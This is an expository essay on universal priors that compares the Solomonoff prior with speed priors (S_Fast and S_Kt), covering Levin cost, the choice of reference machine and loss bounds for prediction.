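# Should an ideal reasoner penalize hypotheses for their computation time?

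## Universal priors and the question of running time

A universal prior is a rule that assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The best known is the Solomonoff prior, M, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. M gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its program is, regardless of how long the program takes to run. A program that needs a trillion years for each bit of output gets the same weight as a program of the same length that needs a microsecond. Speed priors also penalize running time. Whether an ideal reasoner should do so depends a good deal on what one thinks a starting probability is for.

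### Why a learner needs a prior

A Bayesian reasoner assigns each hypothesis a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. When data arrive, she multiplies her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This rule does not supply the credences she needs before seeing any data, which are called the prior.

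A reasoner can't avoid the choice by treating all hypotheses alike, because she must favour some from the outset to learn anything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a small example. Someone wants to learn a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. She sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. Most people would guess 0. But about 288 quintillion functions (19^16) agree with the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given value. If she began with equal credence in every function, her credence in each possible answer is still 1/19, the same as before she looked. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either, because guessing the next problem from the previous ones is itself a learning problem, and equal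 credence fails there for the same reason.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes what it calls the Bayesian establishment view, on which rationality requires coherent credences and updating by the rule above but puts no constraint on the prior. On this view, no penalty of any kind could be obligatory, including one for running time. The question of whether to penalize running time is therefore interesting only if some priors are better than others in general. The Solomonoff prior is the most developed attempt to specify such a prior.

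### Programs as hypotheses

In Solomonoff's theory, the data are a string of bits, and a hypothesis is a computer program that either outputs the data and their continuation or assigns probabilities to them. Almost any theory that a scientist could state precisely can be written as such a program, provided that a computer could work out the theory's consequences.

A program's output depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition has to fix one, called the reference machine. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) uses a standard design. The machine reads its program from a one-way tape, computes on scratch tapes, and writes its output on another one-way tape, so it can't change a bit once it has written it. It is also universal, meaning that if it is given a description of any other machine followed by a program for that machine, it produces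 the output that the other machine would have produced.

The choice of machine is a weak point in the theory. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, concede that for any string, there is some universal machine on which a one-bit program prints it. They therefore insist on a "natural" machine, one with a short interpreter on some agreed standard machine, but they admit that nobody has agreed on the standard. The theory does guarantee that changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. That constant is small relative to a long run of data, but it can outweigh a short one. Running times also change with the machine, although Filan and colleagues assume a reference machine that can simulate any other with only a polynomial increase in time.

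In the Solomonoff prior a program p has the weight 2^(-length of p), with the length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this, perhaps surprisingly, from an assumption of complete even-handedness. Suppose that the world runs on some program of at most 100 bits, and give every string of 100 bits the same probability, 2^(-100). A program of 60 bits leaves the last 40 bits of such a string unread. All 2^40 ways of filling them in therefore behave identically, and the program collects a total probability of 2^40 × 2^(-100) = 2^(-60). Shorter programs leave more room for filler and so collect more. Coin tosses lead to the same figure, since 2^(-60) is the chance that sixty tosses spell out the program. The prior probability of a string x is the sum of these weights:

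M(x) = Σ 2^(-length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each program enters the sum once, without its filler. M(x) is thus the probability that the reference machine, fed with random bits, prints something that starts with x. (Sterkenburg doubts that the derivation justifies any preference for short programs, because other starting distributions over the input yield the same class of priors.)

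Suppose the data are 200 bits, alternating 010101, and two programs could have produced them. The program lengths here are invented. One program, 50 bits long, prints 01 forever. The other, 60 bits long, prints 01 five hundred times and then only zeros; the ten extra bits encode the switch. Their prior weights are 2^(-50) and 2^(-60), so the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. Both programs give the observed bits probability 1, so the data don't change these odds, and a reasoner who considered only these two would put about 99.9 per cent of her credence on the pattern continuing. Her credence won't change until bit 1,002, the first on which the programs disagree.

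### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

Solomonoff induction uses M to predict the next bit. The probability it gives a bit is M of the string with that bit added, divided by M of the string so far. Its main attraction is a guarantee, which the example illustrates. If the 50-bit program is the source of the data, it contributes 2^(-50) to M(x) for every initial stretch x of the sequence, so M(x) never falls below that value. The product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to the successive bits is at least as large as M(x). The predictor's total log loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of this product, so it can never exceed 50, even over an endless sequence. Over a long enough sequence, the predictor must therefore put nearly all its probability on the right bit nearly all the time.

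The same reasoning covers sources that involve chance. For any computable source, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor who knew the source from the start by at most a constant, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. The bound on wrong guesses is a little weaker. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give a bound of E + O(√E) errors, where E is the number the informed predictor makes, so the excess can grow, but more slowly than E.

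None of these bounds depends on running time. The constant is the same for a source that takes 2^1000 steps to produce each bit as for a fast source with a program of the same length. This generality is a large part of what we could lose by adding a time penalty.

The guarantee applies to predictions that no computer can calculate exactly. To know M(x) exactly, one would have to know which programs ever print x. A program that has not printed x after a billion steps may do so on the next step or never, and Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out any general method of telling which. One can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one as it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but one never knows how far it still has to go. The predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals, so an approximation may move away from the right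 value before it comes back. Leike and Hutter classify such quantities as limit computable, which means that one can stop the calculation at any time and read off a provisional answer, and the answers eventually converge, but one cannot tell when they are close.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963. Sterkenburg's version of the argument starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave probability one half or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. Ebtekar and colleagues add that generating the sequence takes only about as much time as running the predictor. A learner designed to handle every source up to some level of computational difficulty must therefore be expected to need more computation than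 the sources do.

### How long a short program can run

A short program can run for a very long time before it prints anything, and no computable function of its length limits the delay. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every n-bit program that prints anything prints its first bit within f(n) steps. We could then solve the halting problem. To find out whether a computation ever finishes, we would write a program that carries it out and then prints a bit, and run that program for f(n) steps, where n is its length. If it had printed nothing by then, the computation would never finish. Turing proved that no method can decide this for every computation, so f cannot exist. Whatever computable limit we choose, even one that grows far faster than 2^(2^n), some programs will exceed it and still eventually print. M gives these programs their full weight of 2^(-length).

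Such hypotheses can look ordinary when written down. One example is a program that prints the binary digits of π from position 2^(2^100) onward. The starting position takes only a few symbols to write, so the program is barely longer than one that starts from the first digit, and its weight is only modestly lower. Yet every known way of finding the first of those remote digits takes more steps than any physical computer could perform. If the 50-bit program above needed 2^80 steps to print the 200 bits on the reference machine and the 60-bit program needed 2^10, the odds would still be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the slow one, but a penalty for running time could easily reverse them.

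### Three meanings of "ideal reasoner"

Whether the odds should be reversed depends on what kind of reasoner is supposed to hold them. In the literature, the ideal reasoner sometimes has unlimited computation. Leike and Hutter present Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealized agent that uses it to plan, as proposed answers to the question of what one could do with infinite computing power. "Infinite" is literal here, since no finite amount of work is sure to yield M(x) exactly. Such a reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows all the consequences of whatever it considers. Slow programs are no burden to it, so any reason it has to penalize them must come from the world or from what is at stake, not from its own workload.

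*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) objects that assuming omniscience is unrealistic when, for instance, somebody offers bets on remote digits of π. This suggests another ideal, a reasoner that makes the best possible use of limited computation. The statistician I. J. Good drew this distinction in 1971, calling perfect rationality "type I" and the limited kind "type II". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* takes up Good's distinction and warns, admittedly without proof, that designs aimed at perfect rationality and then sped up may be poor starting points for a reasoner with limited computation. Such a reasoner has to account for computing time, but not necessarily in its prior. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) holds that a complete theory of decision should include the resources that reasoning uses, and describes existing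 resource-bounded versions of the Solomonoff prior as somewhat ad hoc.

The ideal can also be treated as a standard that limited reasoners try to approach but never reach. Solomonoff called his theory a kind of "gold standard" for induction, and Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with chess, where searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play, but practical programs do well by searching a small part of the tree. On this reading, the running time of hypotheses matters through the approximation. Sterkenburg describes the usual procedure as putting a finite bound on the number of computation steps and letting the bound grow. Such a bound is the harshest possible time penalty, since it gives zero weight to every program that overruns it, but a person who imposes it need not think those programs any less likely to be true. Sterkenburg doubts that the standard offers much guidance,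 because any computable method counts as an approximation to M on some choice of reference machine, and every approximation loses the universal guarantee that made M attractive. If he is right, anyone who wants to defend a particular way of handling slow programs will have to argue for it directly instead of appealing to its closeness to M.

The correct answer may therefore depend on whether the reasoner has limited computing power. An unlimited reasoner might have no reason to penalize hypotheses for their running time, while a limited one has several.

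### The reasons for a charge, and the objection

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in 2002. One argument for penalizing computation time is that it makes inference more tractable. Filan and colleagues describe the speed prior as a computable alternative to M, whose incomputability has limited its use. Another argument is that our world may itself be the output of a fast computation, in which case fast programs are more likely to describe it correctly. A third is that the time a reasoner spends on slow hypotheses could be better used elsewhere. Finally, a time penalty might protect a reasoner from hypotheses that combine a short, slow program with enormous stakes, or that a hostile party could exploit.

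One objection to all these arguments is that the truth of a hypothesis does not depend on how much computation it takes to work out its consequences. The statistician Mark Schervish made a related remark in 1985, quoted by Sterkenburg, that nature, so far as he knew, is not subject to the limits of computability that bind statisticians. The objection is stronger against some of the arguments than others. If the world really can be computed quickly, that is a fact about the world, and a reasoner who knows it has ordinary grounds for lower credence in slow programs. If the only problem is that slow programs take too long to run, she can decide not to run them without changing her credence in them.

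## How a time penalty is written into a prior

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Correcting this requires a rule for weighing running time against program length. The usual rule comes from Leonid Levin's work in the 1970s, and both of the main speed priors use it.

### Levin cost

The Levin cost of printing the data x with a program p is

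length of p + log2 t(p,x)

where t(p,x) is the number of steps that p takes on the reference machine to print x. Kt(x) is the lowest Levin cost of any program that prints x. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the running time costs one bit, the same as one more bit of program. A million steps cost about 20 bits and a trillion steps about 40.

One reason for this rate is that it reflects the work of a blind search. Suppose someone wants a program that prints x and has no idea where to look. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, which roughly doubles the work of trying them all. Letting every candidate run for twice as long also doubles the work, so one extra bit of length adds about as much work as doubling the time limit.

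Some measures also add the number of steps itself. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) describes one by Eric Allender, which is the smallest sum of a program's length and running time. In Allender's measure, each program receives an index and has to produce only the bit of x at that position, which is easier than printing all of x. If a prior added one bit per step to the length of a program that prints all of x, the total for a million-bit string would be at least a million bits, since printing it takes at least a million steps. Even a string of a million zeros would then be no more probable than a particular sequence of a million coin tosses.

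Even with the logarithm, some slow programs receive a very large time penalty. One is the earlier example of a program that prints the digits of π from position 2^(2^100) onward. Every known method needs at least about one step for each digit it skips, so the program's time penalty is about 2^100 bits, which is more than 10^30.

### From running everything to a prior

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the report from which the speed prior paper grew, Schmidhuber asks for the best way to write a program that computes every computable string. The program could list all strings in order of size, but it would reach a string of n ones only after about 2^n others. His procedure FAST, adapted from a search method of Levin's, runs programs instead. In phase i, it gives each program p of length at most i a budget of 2^(i - length of p) steps. In phase 5, for example, a 2-bit program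 gets eight steps and a 5-bit program gets one. The next phase restarts these programs from the beginning with twice the budget.

A program prints x in phase i exactly when its Levin cost is at most i, so x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in all, because no complete program is the beginning of another and so the programs' shares of the time, 2^(-length), can't add up to more than one. Filan and colleagues instead count every bit string of up to i bits as a candidate, which gives i × 2^i steps. FAST is therefore slower than the fastest program for a given sequence by at most a constant factor, however long the sequence gets. That factor can be huge, about 2^51 for a 50-bit program.

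The step from this procedure to a probability is a postulate. Schmidhuber proposes that all the data that the most efficient way of computing everything can't produce within t steps should together have a prior probability inversely proportional to t. Each phase of FAST takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gives it half the probability. Within a phase, he weights programs by length, as Solomonoff did:

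S_Fast(x) = Σ over phases i = 1, 2, 3, ... of 2^(-i) × [Σ 2^(-length of p), over all programs p that print x in phase i]

As i grows, the budgets stop mattering and the sum in square brackets approaches M(x). Schmidhuber concludes that using M amounts to picking a phase at random from a distribution that gives zero probability to every phase whose number one could compute. He thinks no reasonable view of computation would allow this.

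A second algorithm, GUESS, generates data with these probabilities. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, it sets a budget of 2^i steps. It then starts the reference machine with an empty program tape. Whenever the machine needs another bit of program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply one and halves the budget, which divides the time equally between programs that continue with 0 and programs that continue with 1. The run ends when the number of steps exceeds the budget. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output of such a run begins with x.

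Suppose program A is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, about a million, to print the data. GUESS can print the data using A only if a thousand coin tosses spell out A, which has probability 2^(-1000). The budget must also still cover 2^20 steps after a thousand halvings, so it must start at 2^1020 or more, which has probability 2^(-1019). A's length counts twice, because the coin must spell out the program and because each bit halves the budget.

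### Charging for length once or twice

Filan and colleagues prove that this happens for every program. Up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(-2 × length of p) / t(p,x), over all programs p that print x

The proof considers a single program, which first prints x in the phase whose number is its Levin cost, rounded up. That phase has a weight of about 2^(-length)/t, which already penalizes length, and S_Fast multiplies it by 2^(-length) again. The program also prints x in every later phase, but each phase has half the weight of the one before, so the repetitions only double the program's contribution.

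Their own prior, S_Kt, drops the second charge:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(-length of p) / t(p,x), over all programs p that print x

Each program thus has the weight 2^(-Levin cost). S_Kt gives every program that prints x in phase i of FAST the same weight, 2^(-i), up to a constant factor, regardless of the program's length.

S_Kt also satisfies the postulate as stated in Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003), which requires the total probability to be "at most" inversely proportional to t. If no program can print certain data within t steps, S_Kt gives each program that prints them less than 1/t of its weight in M, because the program runs for more than t steps. The weights of these programs in M add up to at most one, so the data have a total probability of at most 1/t. For example, all the data that take more than a million steps to compute have a total probability of at most one millionth.

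The two speed priors can give different results from each other as well as from M. Suppose program B prints the same data as A and is ten bits shorter, but takes 2^40 steps, about a million times as many as A.

| Program | Length | Running time | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 bits | 2^20 steps | 2^(-1000) | 2^(-1020) | 2^(-2020) |
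| B | 990 bits | 2^40 steps | 2^(-990) | 2^(-1030) | 2^(-2020) |

M favours B by 1,024 to 1, and S_Kt favours A by 1,024 to 1. S_Fast ties them, up to a constant factor, because it counts B's ten-bit advantage twice, which offsets B's 20-bit disadvantage in running time. Despite its name, S_Fast penalizes running time less, relative to length, than S_Kt does. Saving one bit of length makes up for a fourfold increase in running time under S_Fast, but only a twofold increase under S_Kt. S_Fast ranks individual programs in the same order as a prior that counted length once and divided by the square root of t.

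### A charge that grows with the data

The running time in these formulas is the time a program takes to print all the data so far, so the penalty grows as data arrive. A program that prints n bits in n^2 steps has a time penalty of about 20 bits after a thousand bits of data, and about 40 bits after a million.

As a result, the odds between two programs can change even though both have predicted every bit correctly. Suppose A and B both need 2^10 steps to print each bit. A's 2^20 steps have produced 1,024 bits, while B spent nearly all of its 2^40 steps on preparation before it printed the first one. After 2^30 bits, about a billion, A has used 2^40 steps and B about 2^41. Their Levin costs are now 1,040 and 1,031, so the odds under S_Kt, which were 1,024 to 1 in favour of A, are now 512 to 1 in favour of B, while the odds under M have not changed.

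This looks odd from a Bayesian point of view, since no observation has counted against A. It makes more sense in terms of GUESS, where the hypothesis is that A produces the data and has not yet used up its budget. Each further step makes the second part less likely. B had already run for 2^40 steps when the comparison began, so another 2^40 only halved its weight, while A's weight fell by a factor of about a million. Because a program can run out of budget, some of the probability goes to the data stopping, and the probabilities that a speed prior gives to a next bit of 0 and a next bit of 1 can add up to less than one. This is also true of M, because some of its programs never print another bit, but under a speed prior even a program that would print forever loses weight in this way.

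Filan and colleagues prove that if some program prints the first n bits within f(n) steps, the share of S_Kt contributed by programs whose running times grow faster than f(n) shrinks to zero as n increases. Schmidhuber had proved the same for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues know of no other distributions that have both this property and the 1/t bound. A and B both approach the same number of steps per bit, so neither one's share shrinks to zero, and B eventually gets more weight because it is shorter.

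### Cutoffs and time bounds fixed in advance

A simpler way to penalize slow programs is to stop every program after a set number of steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) does this to obtain a version of the speed prior that a machine can evaluate in finite time. For a fixed length n, it stops programs after n^2 steps so that simulating the universal machine takes only polynomial time. According to the paper, convergence to the full speed prior is not guaranteed under this or any other finite limit.

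The effect of a cutoff depends on where it falls. A limit of 2^30 steps admits A and excludes B. A limit of 2^50 admits both, and because their running times then make no further difference, B is again ahead by 1,024 to 1. A limit of 2^10 excludes both. No later evidence can bring back a program that has exceeded the limit. S_Kt, by contrast, always gives B some weight, so B could still take the lead if the next bit refuted A and all the other serious rivals.

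Complexity theorists make a similar distinction between two ways of measuring a string's complexity. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) contrasts time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a preset time limit, with Levin's Kt, which includes the program's running time in the measure.

A limit can also grow with the data. Vladimir Vovk proposed a predictor of this kind in 1989, which Filan and colleagues compare with their own. One chooses a polynomial in advance, say n^3, and a limit on how much of a program the machine may read. Vovk's predictor then learns any source whose probabilities some program can compute within those limits. The predictor itself runs in polynomial time, which is a considerable advantage, but it can fail on sources that need a larger polynomial than the one chosen. S_Kt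 requires no such choice, since it covers every source whose probabilities one can estimate in any polynomial time. Schmidhuber objects more broadly that no prior built on time bounds has a convincing motivation outside fairly specialized applications.

### Why 1/t?

A similar complaint applies to dividing by t, since a prior could divide by t^2 or √t instead. Doubling the running time would then lower a program's weight as much as adding two bits or half a bit to its length. When a program's weight is 2^(-length)/t^c, A gets more weight than B if c is greater than one half and less if c is smaller. The name "speed prior" doesn't identify a single formula either. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a forum post, uses it for a class of priors, some of which combine the running time of a Turing machine with description length, while others measure the size and depth of circuits.

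Schmidhuber derives 1/t by halving the probability whenever the computation time doubles. Quartering it would have given 1/t^2. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he defends his choice informally by saying that most of the data on your computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours, and very few took days. This supports a decline in probability but doesn't establish how steep it should be. The files on a computer also reflect how long their owner was willing to wait.

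Schmidhuber also appeals to limited resources, but someone generating data on a limited average budget would seem to have reason to choose a steeper penalty than his 1/t. GUESS sets a budget of 2^i steps with probability 2^(-i), so each possible budget adds one step to the average. There are infinitely many possible budgets, so the average is infinite, and Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time of GUESS is unbounded. A penalty of 1/t^a, with any exponent a above one, would make the average budget finite.

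The search argument explains the exponent on t better, at least for S_Kt. FAST needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 2^length × t to reach a given program, and the program's weight in S_Kt is the reciprocal of that number. The exponent is one because trying twice as many programs and running each for twice as long both double the work. This is a good reason to search in a certain order, but to make it a reason for believing some programs more than others, one would have to explain why the truth should be easy to find. The known results about prediction don't favour a particular exponent either, since Filan and colleagues' argument for their loss bound would work for any fixed power of t.

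### Which machine's clock?

The choice of exponent is hard to separate from the choice of machine. Changing the reference machine has little effect on the comparison of program lengths here, because the interpreter lengthens A and B by the same number of bits, so the odds between them don't change. But with the polynomial slowdown that Filan and colleagues allow, t steps on one machine may become t^2 or t^3 on another. Because the time penalty in bits is proportional to the logarithm of the running time, it doubles if t becomes t^2.

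Suppose we keep the programs and data the same but move A and B to a machine that squares every running time. A now takes 2^40 steps and B takes 2^80. S_Kt favours A by 2^30 to 1, or about a billion to one, instead of 1,024 to 1. S_Fast favours A by about a million to one, instead of giving them equal weight. On a faster machine, where every running time is the square root of the original, S_Kt gives them equal weight and S_Fast favours B by 1,024 to 1.

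Quadratic slowdowns do occur between standard designs. Machines with a single tape can incur them, so Schmidhuber recommends machines with several work tapes. If everyone follows this recommendation, the problem largely disappears. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* uses a time-optimal universal machine, which takes at most about log t times as long as the machine it simulates. This adds only about five bits to the charge for B and about four to the charge for A, plus a constant for both. But people then have to agree on a family of machines as well as a standard for short interpreters, whereas the Solomonoff prior requires agreement only on the standard for short interpreters.

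Schmidhuber treats this difficulty as minor. In 2000 he held that if our universe came from GUESS running on some unknown machine, the true distribution would be essentially the same as one calculated on our machine. In 2003 he argued that the speed prior on our machine dominates the speed prior on the other, meaning that it gives every data string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other prior gives it. This is right if the two machines differ in speed by a constant factor. But if the difference is quadratic, running the other machine's programs through an interpreter guarantees only a fraction proportional to 1/t, where t is the running time on the other machine and grows with the data.

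How much the choice of machine matters depends on what the penalty is for. A reasoner who wants to account for her own computing time can measure it on her own computer. If she means the penalty as a claim about which hypotheses are likely to be true, she must measure time on whatever machine generates the world, which means assuming that such a machine exists.

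## What a time penalty does to prediction

Suppose that computation is free, so that a reasoner can use the exact probabilities of any prior, however long they take to calculate. She might still wonder whether a time penalty would improve her predictions. Every program takes at least one step, so dividing its weight by its running time can never raise the weight. Each term in the sum for S_Kt(x) is therefore no larger than the corresponding term in the sum for M(x), and

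M(x) ≥ S_Kt(x) for every string x

A higher probability for the data means a lower total log loss, so a predictor that uses M never has a larger total loss than one that uses S_Kt, even if a very fast program produced the data. Its total loss is also never larger than that of a predictor that uses S_Fast, because S_Fast is an average of sums that never exceed M(x).

### What M can lose to a speed prior

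A speed prior can still predict a particular bit better than M. Suppose programs A (1,000 bits, 2^20 steps) and B (990 bits, 2^40 steps) from the previous section are the only serious candidates, they disagree about the next bit, and A predicts it correctly. M had given B 1,024 times as much weight as A, so M incurs about 10 bits of log loss on this bit, while S_Kt, which had given A more weight, loses almost nothing. But S_Kt had already lost about 1,020 bits on the earlier data, compared with 990 for M. The totals are now about 1,020 and 1,000, so M's total is still lower.

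Part of the speed prior's loss comes from the probability it reserves for the data ending. A reasoner who knows that another bit is coming would rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to one. Rescaling can help a speed prior more than it helps M, and the simple inequality may then fail, but only by a constant factor. The general form of the bound in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) implies that M's guarantee also applies to the rescaled speed prior, because it is a computable probability distribution. M can therefore lose to it by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the shortest program that calculates the speed prior's predictions. This number doesn't grow with the data, though it might matter when there is little data.

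The speed priors have no such guarantee against M. Because the rescaled speed prior is computable, Putnam's construction can be used against it. At each step, the construction picks a bit to which the speed prior gave probability one half or less. The speed prior therefore loses at least one bit on every symbol of the resulting sequence, while M's total loss never exceeds the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

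*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a prior can be close to M on average and still lack M's guarantee. It considers predictors whose expected log loss exceeds that of a universal mixture like M by at most some small amount η, where the expectation uses the mixture's own probabilities. For infinitely many sources, some predictor within this limit has a total squared error of at least the order of K + η × 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source. If η is a thousandth and K is 50, the second term is about a trillion. The error can be this large because a source with a 50-bit program has a weight of only about 2^(-50) in the mixture, so terrible predictions on its data barely affect the average. The theorem is about approximations in general and is not specific to speed priors, but it means that any guarantee for a speed prior must be proved separately.

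### What the penalty costs

Such guarantees exist for fast sources. If a program p prints the data x, it contributes 2^(-length of p)/t(p,x) to S_Kt(x), and therefore

log loss of S_Kt on x ≤ length of p + log2 t(p,x)

The corresponding limit for M is the length of p, so the time penalty raises the limit by log2 t(p,x). This increase is small if the running time is polynomial. For example, a program that prints n symbols in n^3 steps takes 10^18 steps to print a million symbols, which adds about 60 bits to the limit. This is negligible when spread over a million symbols, and another million symbols would add only three more bits.

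The cost is greater for slower sources. These are the time parts of the limit for several running times:

| Steps needed to print n bits | After 1,000 bits of data | After a million bits of data |
|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 30 bits | 60 bits |
| 2^√n | 32 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 2^(n/10) | 100 bits | 100,000 bits |
| 2^n | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

In the first two rows, the loss per symbol shrinks towards zero, so the predictor eventually learns the source almost perfectly. With a running time of 2^(cn), the limit allows a loss of c bits per symbol, no matter how much data arrives. At c = 1, the limit guarantees nothing better than guessing, because assigning each bit a probability of 1/2 also loses one bit per symbol. The value of c depends on the reference machine. On a machine that squares every running time, a source with c = 1/2 becomes one with c = 1.

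S_Kt never does much worse than guessing, however slow the source is. For any n-bit string x, one program that prints x contains a copy of it, and this program is fast and about n bits long. Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt therefore gives every n-bit string a probability of at least 2^(-n) divided by a polynomial in n. M's total loss on a million of the remote digits of π from the earlier example is small, because a short program prints them. Under S_Kt, that program's time penalty is about 2^100 bits, far more than the million or so bits needed to copy the digits out. Unless there is a fast way to calculate these digits, a reasoner who uses S_Kt will treat them as noise.

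The table gives only upper limits on loss, so a large limit doesn't prove that a speed prior predicts badly. But S_Fast can be proved to fail on some sequences. Filan and colleagues show that a machine can approximate S_Fast(x) to any accuracy in exponential time. Putnam's construction can use this approximation instead of the exact values, and it then generates a sequence in exponential time. On that sequence, the rescaled S_Fast never gives the correct next bit a probability much above one half. S_Fast therefore never learns to predict some sources with exponential running times, although M learns them after a bounded loss.

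### The theorems of 2016

Filan and colleagues were the first to prove loss bounds for prediction with a speed prior. Their setting differs slightly from the one above: the predictor names a bit and then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. They compare its loss with that of an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities.

For S_Kt, the source may involve chance, but it must be *estimable in polynomial time*. This means that a machine can calculate, in polynomial time, a fraction that stays within a constant factor of the true probability of any string. If L is the informed predictor's expected total loss over n bits, the expected total loss of a predictor based on S_Kt exceeds it by at most

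2D + 2√(L × D)

where D measures how far S_Kt's expected log loss exceeds the informed predictor's, and grows no faster than a constant times log n. To get a sense of the size, suppose that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. After a million tosses the informed predictor, who always guesses heads, has made about 300,000 errors. If D is 80, the theorem allows the S_Kt predictor about 10,000 more. In general the excess is at most of the order of √(n log n), so the excess per bit falls to zero.

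The formula is one of a family of results that hold for many kinds of Bayesian mixtures. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* notes that such results are limited because they concern expected loss and depend on the source, whereas some other prediction algorithms have bounds that hold for every individual sequence.

To show that D grows this slowly, Filan and colleagues turn the source into a machine that treats its input as the position of a point between 0 and 1. The machine divides this interval among the possible outputs, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability, and prints the output whose stretch contains the point. Probable strings have wide stretches, so a few input bits are enough to locate a point inside one. For example, a string with probability 1/1,024 needs at most about 12 bits. The input for any string x is therefore about as long as the informed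 predictor's log loss on x, and the machine runs in polynomial time. The universal machine can imitate it with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. S_Kt(x) is then at least the true probability of x divided by a polynomial in n, so the time penalty adds at most the logarithm of that polynomial to the log loss.

When the source is deterministic, the informed predictor makes no errors. Each error by the S_Kt predictor adds at least one bit of log loss, because the predictor must have given the right bit a probability of one half or less. If a 50-bit program prints the first n bits in n^3 steps, the S_Kt predictor therefore makes at most 110 errors in the first million bits, compared with at most 50 under M. The limit for S_Fast is about 160, plus a constant, because it penalizes program length twice. Filan and colleagues prove that the number of errors grows only logarithmically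 for both speed priors if a program can print the deterministic source's output in polynomial time.

Counting length twice is much more harmful when the source involves chance. The longer a random string is, the more input is needed to specify it, and S_Fast counts all of that input twice. The proof therefore shows only that S_Fast(x) is at least the *square* of the true probability, divided by a polynomial. For a fair coin, this allows a loss of two bits per toss, more than guessing would lose. Filan and colleagues left open whether S_Fast can predict such sources, although they suspected that their result for S_Kt does not carry over. No published result seems to have settled this since.

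If S_Fast's probabilities behaved like the squares of the true probabilities, a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time would produce odds of 0.81 to 0.01 for heads, or a probability of nearly 99 per cent. The predictor would still guess heads every time, so it might not make many extra errors. But a reasoner who bet at these odds would be badly overconfident, and her log loss would exceed the informed predictor's by a fixed average amount per toss. This calculation only suggests what might go wrong, because the square is a lower limit on S_Fast, not an estimate of it.

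### How slow programs lose their influence

The previous section mentioned that programs lose their share of a speed prior if their running times grow faster than a rival's. The proof is short. Let some program of L bits print the first n bits of the data within f(n) steps. It contributes at least 2^(-L)/f(n) to S_Kt. Now take all the programs that need at least g(n) steps to print the same bits, where g grows faster than f. By the same reasoning as for the 1/t bound, they contribute at most 1/g(n) together. The slow programs' contribution, relative to that of the one fast program, is at most

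2^L × f(n)/g(n)

and this falls to zero as n grows, because 2^L is fixed. However many slow programs fit the data, they can't make up for their speed by their numbers.

How soon this happens depends on the gap in speed. Suppose the fast program is 50 bits long and takes n^2 steps. Programs that take 2^n steps have a combined share of less than one part in a hundred billion after 100 bits of data. For programs that take n^3 steps, the bound doesn't limit their share until there are more than 2^50 (about 10^15) bits of data. Quadratic and cubic programs can therefore coexist under a speed prior for as long as any actual reasoner is likely to be observing, although the cubic ones steadily lose weight relative to the quadratic ones.

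Schmidhuber draws a practical rule from the corresponding theorem for S_Fast. After a long run of data x, one should predict the continuation y for which the whole string xy has the lowest Levin cost. He also concludes that, under the speed prior, the continuation is computable within about 2^Kt(x) steps, up to a constant factor, with probability approaching one. A reasoner who starts with this prior will therefore become nearly certain that the data did not come from a much slower program. She would become just as certain if the real source were a slow program that had so far agreed with a fast one. The proof uses no evidence about how the data arose, so the theorem can't be a reason to adopt the prior.

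### Zero probability for endless data

Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so by the 1/t bound, all n-bit strings have a total probability of at most about 1/n under a speed prior. This bound falls to zero as n grows, so the hypothesis that the data will go on forever has probability zero, as does every infinite sequence. Under M, by contrast, an infinite sequence that a 50-bit program prints has a probability of at least 2^(-50).

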